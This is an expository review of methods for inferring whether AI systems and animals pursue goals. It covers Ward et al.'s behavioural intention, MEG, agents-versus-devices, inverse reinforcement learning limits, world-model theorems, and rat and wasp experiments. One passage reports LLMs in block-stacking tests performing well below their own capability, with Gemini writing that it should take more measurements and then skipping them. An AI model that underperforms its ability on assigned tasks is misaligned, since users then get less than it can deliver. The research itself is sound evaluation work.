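In other words, once Y is guaranteed, the alternative is at least as good. Y must also contain nothing superfluous. Alice might give to charity because she wants to help, to look generous and to get a tax deduction, where no one of these would be enough alone. All three belong in Y. The newsletter that she gets as a donor does not, because leaving it out makes no difference. (The full definition also restricts the guarantee to the circumstances in which the system's choice matters, so that a lucky accident doesn't count as intended.)

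Checking this inequality requires knowing the system's beliefs and utilities. The behavioural version does without them by using a *policy oracle*, written Γ, which gives the policy that the system would adopt under each possible intervention. If M is a causal model of the environment, the system has a *behavioural intention* to cause Y when

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed)

which means that the system changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed.

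Ward and colleagues prove that the two kinds of intention coincide under two conditions. The oracle must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that under every intervention it gives a policy that maximises expected utility. It must also choose π over π̂ only if π is strictly better.

The proof relies on the fact that fixing Y at the values π would produce does not change how well π does. So if an optimal system switches from π to π̂ when Y is guaranteed, π̂ must then do at least as well as π did, which is what subjective intention requires. Conversely, if π̂ does better than π once Y is guaranteed, an optimal system will switch to it. If they do equally well, the tie-breaking rule makes it switch.

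Robust optimality requires a perfect response to every possible change in how the model's variables depend on one another, including changes unlike anything in training. No realistic trained network satisfies this condition, and the theorem gives no bound on how wrong its conclusion can be for a system that nearly does. The theorem also assumes that the system maximises some utility, which is most of what the experimenter wanted to know, so it is useful for finding out what an agent intends once we already know that the agent is optimal.

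Without the condition, the behavioural definition is very permissive, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a lamp with a light sensor comes on at dusk but stays off if someone else lights the room first. Under the definition, the lamp intended the room to be light.

The definition is also awkward for G. Suppose the experimenter arranges to carry the agent to (5,5) after eight moves, wherever it is by then. R makes its usual moves, and so does G, because its inputs contain no information about the arrangement. Strictly, then, neither policy intends to reach the goal. If the experimenter instead moves the goal to (2,1), next to the start, G takes one step and stops, while R carries on to (5,5). This is a different intervention, since it changes where the goal is instead of making the outcome independent of what the agent does.

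Ward and colleagues make a similar substitution in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far right of the level kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin right in front of it, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its behaviour, and they conclude that this agent intended to get the coin.

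Ward and colleagues also try the definition on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin unless they were allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical attention. The evidence is weak, because a model could have learned separately what people advise in each situation.

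Another of their tests shows how hard it is to guarantee an outcome in words. GPT-4 translated a set of dangerous instructions, but refused when the user claimed to know already how to do what they described. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated them in order to teach the user. But the user's claim also named what the instructions were for, so the intervention changed two things at once and wasn't surgical. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions' purpose before, or the claim may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

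### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The maximum entropy goal-directedness of MacDermott and colleagues, or MEG, gives a score instead of a yes or no. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility U than by assuming that it chooses at random:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(d | o) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the option the system took, o is what it observed, and n is the number of options it had. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The predictions π′ come from a set of policies that contains, for each attainable level of expected utility, the most random policy that attains it. The set therefore includes policies that pursue U well, moderately well and badly. Choosing the most random policy at each level keeps other assumptions about the policies to a minimum.

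Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes to that side 80% of the time. Its utility is +1 with cheese and −1 without. Each π′ then predicts that the mouse picks the cheese side with some probability x, and its score is

0.8 ln(x / 0.5) + 0.2 ln((1 − x) / 0.5)

With x = 0.5 this is 0, and with x = 0.9 it is 0.15. The best prediction is x = 0.8, which gives 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19 nats. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.) A mouse that always picks the cheese side scores ln 2 = 0.69, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because its choices are just as predictable from the utility. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the mouse that avoids cheese a negative score instead.

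The experimenter can compute this without disturbing the mouse, but needs to know what other policies would achieve in the same environment. The comparison with those policies gives a system a score of zero for an outcome it cannot affect, as with the black hole that Rajcic and Søgaard put in the maze. It also lowers the score for outcomes that are easy to bring about. In a small grid with a cliff along one side, the score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when the goal grew from one square to four.

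The formula depends only on the probabilities of the system's actions, not on how the system produces them. A mouse that consults a mental map and a mouse that turns by reflex toward the smell of cheese therefore both score 0.69 if they always reach the cheese.

The same thing happens with R and G on the grid. Let the utility be 1 for standing on (5,5) after eight moves, and 0 otherwise. With four possible actions per move, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences, of which 70 succeed. The most random policy that always succeeds takes each of the 70 equally often, so it assigns probability 1/70 to the route that R and G share. Choosing every move uniformly at random gives that route probability 1/65,536. The planner and the reactive rule therefore both score ln(65,536/70), or 6.84 nats.

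R and G both score even higher on the trivial goal of making exactly those eight moves: 8 ln 4 = 11.09, the highest score possible. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score when the utility rewards exactly the actions it takes, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend measuring goal-directedness toward variables other than the system's own actions.

Moving the goal gives the two policies different scores. If the goal is at (1,5) and the agent has four moves, only one of the 256 possible sequences reaches it. G follows that sequence and scores ln 256 = 5.55 nats. R goes right four times and scores 0.004. MacDermott and colleagues leave recomputing the measure after an intervention for future work, but suggest that it might distinguish real goals from spurious ones that happen to fit the usual circumstances. Recomputing it still couldn't distinguish G from the lookup table.

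### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with pure chance, but the serious rival to a goal is a fixed behavioural pattern. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make that comparison directly. They describe a system either as an *agent*, which pursues some goal with occasional errors, or as a *device*, which maps inputs to outputs. Starting with even odds between the two, Bayes' rule gives

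P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same for the devices.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons, while a device reacts only to its last move and what is on the square in front of it. A device can therefore face 24 possible situations and follow any of about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The table gives −ln A and −ln D for five paths, so a lower number means a better explanation.

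| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The fourth result depends on allowing agents to switch goals. If the comparison includes only agents with a single fixed goal, the agent figure is 92.1 and the triangle is classified as a device. Both explanations fit the random path poorly, and it is classified as a device only because the device explanation fits slightly better.

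These experiments contain no interventions, and R shows why that matters. Suppose the only candidate goal is a balloon on (5,5) and R starts out facing right. Two moves are equally good at each of the first four steps, so an agent that makes no errors would take R's exact route with probability 1/16. Averaging over all possible error rates lowers this to 1/144. For the devices, the probability is only 1/5,600, because most of them would do something else in at least one of the four situations that R meets. The odds are therefore 39 to 1 that R is an agent.

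Watching R repeat the route doesn't give a reliable answer either. By the eighth identical run, the odds favour a device for both R and G. This happens for G because the agent models choose at random between equally good moves, whereas G always picks right over up.

After the experimenter moves the balloon to (1,5), a single run from the start gives odds of 86 to 1 that R is a device and 32 to 1 that G is an agent. However, the reactive policy that steps toward green would also get 32 to 1 odds of being an agent if the balloon were green, because it takes the same path as G and can see further than any of the devices in the comparison.

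Orseau and colleagues don't claim that an agent in their sense must have an internal goal. One of their examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network is entirely reactive, suggesting moves without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. Kenton and colleagues object that a method that looks only at what a system actually does may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, there is too little to describe for one description to be much shorter than another.

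### Goal-directedness relative to capability

None of these measures distinguishes a system that isn't pursuing a goal from one that is pursuing it but can't reach it. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) scores a policy by where it falls between the worst and the best possible policy for bringing about an event, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. R scores 1 for reaching (5,5) and 0 for reaching (1,5), and G scores 1 for both. If the choice between the best and worst policies would have made little difference, the paper draws no conclusion and examines variations, such as a slower car or a pedestrian who was visible earlier. But a system that tried to bring about the event and lacked the skill to do it would still get a low score.

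Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, replace the best possible policy with the best that the system's own capabilities allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

A system that does as well as it can scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and one that acts at random scores 0.

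They asked language models to build towers out of three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest task, the model has to stack the two tallest blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. To find out how well the model can measure, they separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder whose estimates are as inaccurate as the model's and who always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers average 17.2 cm and the model's average 16.1 cm. The model's towers are then 1.1 cm taller than random ones and the simulated builder's are 2.2 cm taller, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.1/2.2 = 0.5.

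A second task asks for two towers of nearly equal height and tests how much effort the model puts into reasoning. In a third, the model builds those towers while the environment replaces 20% of the model's actions with random ones and adds irrelevant text from Wikipedia to 20% of the environment's updates. The first disturbance is an intervention on actions, and the second is an intervention on observations. The last task combines building with measuring.

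Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. None was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed well below its ability.

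The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and on a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task, but that something needn't be an internal goal. A model that has learned to keep its answers short would also measure too little, and Everitt and colleagues note that they tested only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Persistence can also be a habit, since some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same output, so taking many measurements doesn't always mean that a model was trying to be accurate.

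The measure also depends on a clear distinction between what a system can do and what it does, and fixed patterns blur that distinction. R never reaches (1,5), although it needs only four moves up from the start. R can move up, but only when something blocks its way to the right. Whether its failure counts as a lack of ability or a lack of interest depends on how the experimenter divides the task into parts.

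A system can also reach its assigned goal while something else influences its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. They then added a key that opened nothing. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. The success rate alone would barely have shown the key's influence. Arghal and colleagues argue that behavioural scores need support from evidence about what the network represents internally.

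## What has been proved about inferring goals from behaviour

To compute a score such as MEG, an experimenter must first propose a goal. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the experimenter instead tries to infer the goal from the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, which gives each state of the world a number, and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and searches for the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, which is always infinite.

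### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose a mouse lives on two squares, A and B, and can stay or cross at every step. From A it always crosses to B, and on B it always stays. By Ng and Russell's theorem, this policy is optimal exactly when, for each action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each square. P_π gives the chances of moving from one square to another under the mouse's policy, P_a gives the same chances if the mouse always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The discount γ is a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the mouse can expect from each square, so the condition means that the mouse could not increase its total by changing any of its moves. For the two squares it reduces to

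R(B) − R(A) ≥ 0

Any pair of rewards satisfies this as long as B's is at least as high as A's, for example 0 for A and 1 for B, −7 and 2, or 3 and 3.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) point out that adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, only changes the units and never affects a choice. A constant reward also fits any behaviour, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes does equally well under any policy, so no experiment can rule it out. Amin and Singh set these cases aside as *representational*. The mouse example has only this kind of ambiguity, because every non-constant reward that fits the mouse's behaviour has it preferring B.

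With more states, the candidates can differ in ways that matter. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that takes a shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is slightly rewarding too, and the agent passes through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. The two explanations fit equally well until the experimenter moves the walls. In one new layout, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. The agent goes to y, which shows that y is rewarding and gives some idea of how rewarding.

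### An experimenter who chooses the environments

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier work on inferring goals from behaviour used data from one fixed environment. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can choose the environments can infer the goal much better. If the experimenter can choose where every action leads, the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error when the worst state is scored 0 and the best is scored 1.

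The procedure first pairs the states. From either state in a pair, the agent can stay or move to the other, so an optimal agent reveals which it prefers. One environment can contain d/2 such pairs, so each new environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst. In every other state, the experimenter then lets the agent either stay or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when α is 0.3, the state is worth 0.7. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values of α locates this point for all the states at once. For the 25 squares of the grid, five environments would find the best square, five more would find the worst, and another seven would place all the others to within 0.01.

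Few experimenters have such freedom. For those who can only build walls in a maze, Amin and Singh suggest choosing at each stage the layout that is guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They prove that this needs at most a logarithmic factor more layouts than the best possible strategy. In their simulations on 10 by 10 mazes, with rewards between 0 and 10, the largest error averaged more than 5 even for the best method that used a single maze.

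The proof needs assumptions about both the experimenter and the agent. Studying a frozen network in a simulator satisfies the assumptions about the experimenter fairly well, but the assumptions about the agent are harder to satisfy.

| Assumption | Does it hold for a frozen network in a simulator? |
|---|---|
| The experimenter can rearrange the environment freely | Yes, within what the simulator allows |
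| The experimenter sees what the agent does in every state | Yes, because a run can start from any state |
| The agent's reward depends only on the state it reaches | Unknown, since training may also have favoured certain movements |
| The reward is the same in every environment | Unknown, since a new object may change what the agent pursues |
| The agent knows how each new environment works | Only if its inputs contain this information or it can find out during the run |
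| The agent behaves optimally in every new environment | Almost never, because training covered only some environments |

Policy R shows how inferring a goal can go wrong when the last assumption, optimality, is false. A wall at (5,3) traps R at (5,2). An experimenter who assumes R is optimal has to conclude that (5,2) is worth stopping at, and so mistakes R's failure to get round the wall for a second goal. With a discount of 0.9, rewards of 1 for (5,5), 0.77 for (5,2) and 0 for every other square make all of R's moves optimal from every starting square, with or without the wall.

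The procedure does even worse when the actions are rewired. R chooses "right" whenever nothing blocks it. Suppose "right" is the action that stays put in the first stage and takes the gamble in the second. R then picks it every time, and the procedure assigns a reward of 1 to whichever square the experimenter listed first and 0 to the others. These precise values reflect the order of the list, not anything about R. Checking R's choice from both squares in each pair would expose the problem, because R would seem to prefer each square to the other. The procedure would also get G's goal wrong, because G plans as if the controls worked normally.

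### Separating goals from mistakes

One could try to avoid this by inferring the system's mistakes along with its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this is so hard. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer knows the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner. But for any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy. For example, a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

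The mouse on two squares may prefer B and choose well. It may also prefer A and always choose the worse option, or have no preference and cross to B out of habit. Watching it in more environments doesn't separate the first two explanations, because reversing both its preferences and its way of choosing leaves its choice the same in every environment.

It is tempting to reply that the mouse which prefers A and always errs is a needlessly complicated hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any planner and reward determine the policy in one short step, which is to run the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But one can also go from the policy to certain pairs in a few short steps:

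- The system wants nothing and follows the policy anyway.
- At each moment, the system wants only to take the action that the policy prescribes.
- At each moment, the system wants anything but that action, and always does what it wants least.

These pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation of the behaviour can be. By the same reasoning, reversing both a sensible planner and a sensible reward makes the program barely more complex, since it adds only two minus signs.

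This is proved for programming languages that can express the steps briefly. (In a contrived language, any explanation can be the shortest.) Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human being is considerably more complex than the three above. One reason is that a full account of someone's planner would have to capture the fine detail of human biases. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple theory of human rationality despite thousands of years of trying.

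The hypothesis that a system wants nothing and just follows its policy is absurd for humans, but it is true of R and plausible for trained networks in general. For trained networks, the argument means that this hypothesis is always among the simplest, even for G, so simplicity can't be the reason for attributing a goal to a system.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must add assumptions about how the system errs. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions include a view of what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For a network, some of the assumptions could come from knowledge of how it was trained. The argument applies only to inference from the policy. Two networks with the same policy can have quite different activations, so an observer who examined the activations might still tell them apart.

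### Predicting the response to an untested intervention

Suppose we know a system's goal, and we know that it has a model of its world and always takes the action that is best according to that model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that even then, we often can't draw any definite conclusion from its past behaviour about what it will do after an intervention that nobody has tried.

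They assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where people have observed it. In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure has two possible values, and 40% of the observed patients have the value z. Among these patients, treatment 1 always succeeded and treatment 0 succeeded half the time. The AI will now treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at z.

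Treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice. But the other 60% of patients never had blood pressure z in the data, so nobody has seen how the treatments would work on them with blood pressure z. The AI's model might predict that treatment 0 would cure them all and treatment 1 none of them. Let Δ be the success rate that the AI expects from treatment 1 after the intervention, minus the rate it expects from treatment 0. When the AI has no further information about the individual patient, the bound is

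Δ ≥ P₁(z and success) + P₀(z and failure) − 1

where P₁ and P₀ are the observed probabilities under treatments 1 and 0. In words, an observer can be sure that the AI prefers treatment 1 only if the share of patients who had z and recovered with treatment 1, plus the share who had z and did not recover with treatment 0, comes to more than 100%. Here the sum is 40% + 20%, so Δ could be as low as −0.4. Exchanging the treatments gives −0.8 for the opposite preference, so Δ could also be as high as 0.8.

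Bellot and colleagues prove that the bound cannot be improved. They give two models that agree on everything in the data. With blood pressure fixed at z, the first model predicts success rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0, while the second predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. An AI with the first model would therefore choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0.

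If the treatment itself doesn't affect blood pressure, the two shares can't add up to more than twice the share of patients with z. The bound can then rule out a treatment only if z was already present in more than half of the observed cases. As z becomes rarer, the bound approaches −1, where it gives no information. The bound is therefore weakest for predicting a system's response to a really new disturbance from its responses to familiar ones.

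Observing a grounded system in several environments tightens the bound, so testing more interventions helps. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any decision.

The results above assume that the AI's goal is known. If the AI may be pursuing a measure of health other than the recorded one, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, both bounds fall to −1. If the AI's measure counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded one does, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. Knowing a system's goal roughly can therefore be nearly as useful as knowing it exactly, but in this example neither is enough to predict the AI's choice.

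### What good performance does prove

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that makes good decisions after a sufficiently wide range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. "World model" is an ambiguous term, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Here it means a description of which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities.

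The idea of the proof is to find the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, and getting wet is exactly as bad as carrying the umbrella for nothing. The agent should take it when the chance of rain is above one half. An experimenter announces that it will be made to rain on some randomly chosen share q of days, and raises q until the agent starts taking the umbrella. If this happens at q = 0.375, the natural chance of rain p must satisfy

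0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5

so p is 0.2, and anyone can read this off from the agent's choices without measuring the weather. The experimenter can then lower the air pressure and repeat the procedure. If the switch now comes at a smaller q, the agent's choices reflect an effect of pressure on rain. Forcing down the needle of a barometer should make no such difference, provided the agent knows that someone has tampered with it.

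The theorem requires that the experimenter knows the agent's utility function, that the agent is told which change has occurred, and that it does well under all such changes to every relevant variable and under random mixtures of them. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has an error proportional to the shortfall. The agent's decision must not affect the environment. Taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but moving across a grid changes the agent's position, so the theorem does not cover the grid. Richens and Everitt expect that it could be extended to such cases.

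Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that move around, but vary the goal and keep the environment fixed. Their agent receives a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another, and n is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and unchanging rules. The agent must see the state fully and act without randomness. If its chance of success on every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then its choices determine P, the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

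√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.8, n = 201 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.04. The error shrinks as the goals get longer, even for an agent that often fails.

The proof again relies on choices between two options. Suppose a sticky door opens on 80% of attempts. The agent succeeds if it presses a left button and the door then opens at most k times in ten tries, or if it presses a right button and the door then opens more than k times. A capable agent will press the right button for every k up to 7 and the left button from 8 onward, because 8 is the smallest k for which the door is more likely than not to open at most k times. Dividing 8 by the ten tries gives 0.8, the door's opening rate. The experimenter only needs to see which button the agent presses first.

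In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues could recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error, even though every agent they trained failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully see, as long as δ is below one half. It also shows that far fewer goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that aims only at the next state needs no world model, and that nobody could extract one from its choices.

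### Why a world model is not a goal

Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for *any* utility function over its variables. The model therefore does not narrow down which of those utility functions the agent has. Similarly, two drivers with the same accurate street map can be going to different places, and someone who found only the map would not know where either was headed.

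Both theorems also take the goal as given. Richens and Everitt assume that the utility is known, and in the later paper the experimenter supplies a goal with every query. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. An experimenter who has only watched a frozen network behave has only the policy, but inferring the goal by inverse reinforcement learning also requires a world model.

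Proving that a policy "contains" a world model means proving that someone could calculate the model from the policy's outputs. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. A lookup table that listed a good action for every goal and every history would meet the conditions of their theorem. It would therefore contain a world model in their sense, but it would have no more of an internal goal than the table policy on the grid. The theorem doesn't cover G, which does have a goal, because G's only goals are single squares and the error bound is uninformative for goals with one step.

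Cifuentes gives an odder example of how an agent can succeed at a goal while doing little to pursue it. When the agent can't see which state it is in, it can still do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by choosing its first action sensibly and then moving at random. It may then achieve the goal without ever registering that it has.

### What a list of passed tests leaves open

Some reactive rule would pass any finite list of interventions that a policy has passed, even if that rule is only a stored table of responses like Ned Block's. Such a rule is hard to dismiss on general grounds, because simplicity does not favour the explanation that the policy has a goal, and a policy can have a world model without having a goal.

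If a goal and a rule both predict success on every test, by Bayes' theorem success leaves the odds between them unchanged. Those odds depend on how likely training was to produce each. Suppose someone thinks training on the grid had a 60% chance of producing R, a 30% chance of producing the policy that steps toward green, and a 10% chance of producing G. All three get past the shift, the wall at (4,1) and the replaced first move, so the percentages stay the same however often the experimenter repeats those tests. Moving the green goal to (1,5) eliminates R and raises G to 25%. Putting the goal back and building the wall at (5,3) eliminates the policy that steps toward green, which leaves only G of the three. A fourth policy that nobody thought of could also fit these results.

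The starting percentages should be based on what is known about the training. If the goal was always at (5,5), R would have earned as much reward as G with a much simpler rule, so 60% for R may be too low. If the goal moved in every training run, R would have scored badly and is unlikely to have survived training. The size of the network also matters, because a network with a million weights has no room for the full lookup table. A rule of a few lines would fit easily, but people have to train and test systems to find out how often training produces one.

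## Experiments that separate goals from habits in animals and people

For about a century, biologists and psychologists have looked for interventions that would make an animal with a goal behave differently from one with a fixed pattern. Because they could rarely see the rule behind the behaviour, they worked out how an animal following each kind of rule would act in a situation it had never met, and then created that situation.

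### Behaviour that continues without its object

When an egg rolls out of a greylag goose's nest, the goose reaches over it, hooks its bill behind the egg and draws it back in. In 1938 Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported that if someone takes the egg away after the goose has started to pull, the goose keeps drawing its bill back to the nest with nothing under it. This stable action suggests a sequence that runs to its end once triggered, which biologists call a *fixed action pattern*.

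Only the pull is fixed, though. While the egg is there, the goose also moves its bill from side to side to stop the egg from slipping away, and it stops doing this when the egg is gone. This steering responds to touch, so calling egg rolling as a whole either fixed or responsive would be wrong about one part of it.

The digger wasp *Sphex* is a more famous but much less clear example. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check, then comes out to pull the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while the wasp is inside, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again, and supposedly it will repeat this for ever. Dennett and many others have told the story to show that mindless behaviour can seem thoughtful.

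Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he moved one wasp's cricket forty times and the wasp inspected its burrow again each time. But when Fabre tested another colony of the same species, the first wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials, and its neighbours eventually did the same. An American wasp that George and Elizabeth Peckham tested around 1900 did so after four to seven removals. In 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve inspected the burrow again every time, ten dragged the prey in sooner, five gave up searching, and four did not finish for other reasons.

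Repeating the visit may have been useful even to the wasps that kept doing it. Some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they can grip the prey, and Brockmann thought that going in again was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that gets stuck easily. Evolution could have favoured a reactive rule that usually keeps the burrow clear, so this usefulness doesn't show that the wasp has a goal. But repetition that looks pointless is weak evidence of a fixed pattern until the observer knows what the repeated action does.

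### Changing the movements an animal needs

In 1930 the psychologist D. A. Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a flooded maze to food, then put in a raised floor so that they had to wade. After a brief disruption, the rats took the correct route. The outcome was stable even though wading takes different movements from swimming, so the rats can't have learned only a sequence of muscle movements. They could still have been following a reactive rule such as "left at the first junction, right at the second", which works for both swimming and wading.

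Edward Tolman thought that rats learn where things are, and he used a cross-shaped maze to test whether they learn places or turns. Suppose a rat always starts from the south arm and turns right to find food in the east arm. If it starts from the north arm instead, a rat that has learned to turn right will end up in the west arm, and a rat that has learned where the food is will turn left and reach the east arm. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained some rats to go to the same place from either start, and others to make the same turn. All eight rats in the place group learned within eight trials, while five of the eight in the turn group had still not learned after 72. Later experimenters found that the place group's advantage depended on the surroundings, and that rats in a room with few landmarks did better with turns.

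Mark Packard and James McGaugh (1996) found that a single animal can also switch strategies with further training. They trained rats to reach food from one starting point, then tested them from the opposite one after one week of training and again after two. In the first test, most rats went to where the food had been, but in the second, most made the turn they had practised. Packard and McGaugh also injected some of the rats with an anaesthetic that briefly silenced one of two brain regions.

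| Region silenced | After one week | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Most go to the place | Most make the turn |
| Hippocampus | No clear preference | Most make the turn |
| Caudate nucleus | Most go to the place | Most go to the place |

The bottom right cell matters most. After two weeks, a rat behaved as if it had learned only which way to turn, but when its caudate nucleus was silenced, it went to the place. It still knew where the place was, but something else was now controlling its behaviour.

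However, a rat that goes to the right place may not be going there for the food. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, points out that researchers who used mazes often assumed that turning was a habit without testing whether it depended on the reward. The same doubt applies to going to a place, because a rat might approach whichever landmark had been near the food, much as the policy on the grid stepped toward green.

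### Powers's test for the controlled variable

A rat that keeps reaching the food in a maze could be keeping constant the place it reaches, the landmarks it ends up beside, or the series of turns it makes. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), William Powers, an engineer who argued that animals act to keep their perceptions at preferred values, proposed a general way to find out which quantity a system is controlling.

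The experimenter guesses which quantity the system is controlling and disturbs it in several ways. For each disturbance, the experimenter calculates how far the quantity would move if nothing opposed it, and compares this with how far it actually moves. If it moves much less, something is opposing the disturbance. Finally, the experimenter blocks the system's perception of the quantity. If the system was controlling it, the opposition should now fail.

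Powers liked to demonstrate this with two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter holds one end, and a volunteer holds the other and tries to keep the knot over a dot on the table. Suppose the bands are identical and the experimenter pulls one end 10 cm to the left. If the volunteer's hand stayed still, the knot would move 5 cm. If it moves only 0.2 cm, the volunteer has cancelled

1 − 0.2/5 = 96%

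of the disturbance. An observer who didn't know what the volunteer was trying to do could conclude that they were controlling the position of the knot.

But a volunteer who only mirrored the experimenter's hand would do equally well, which is why Powers wanted more than one kind of disturbance. If the experimenter's band is replaced with one twice as stiff, the volunteer has to pull 20 cm to the right to keep the knot still when the experimenter pulls 10 cm to the left. A volunteer who only mirrors will pull 10 cm and let the knot drift by 3.3 cm. Covering the knot also distinguishes mirroring from keeping the knot still, since a volunteer who mirrors needs to see only the experimenter's hand.

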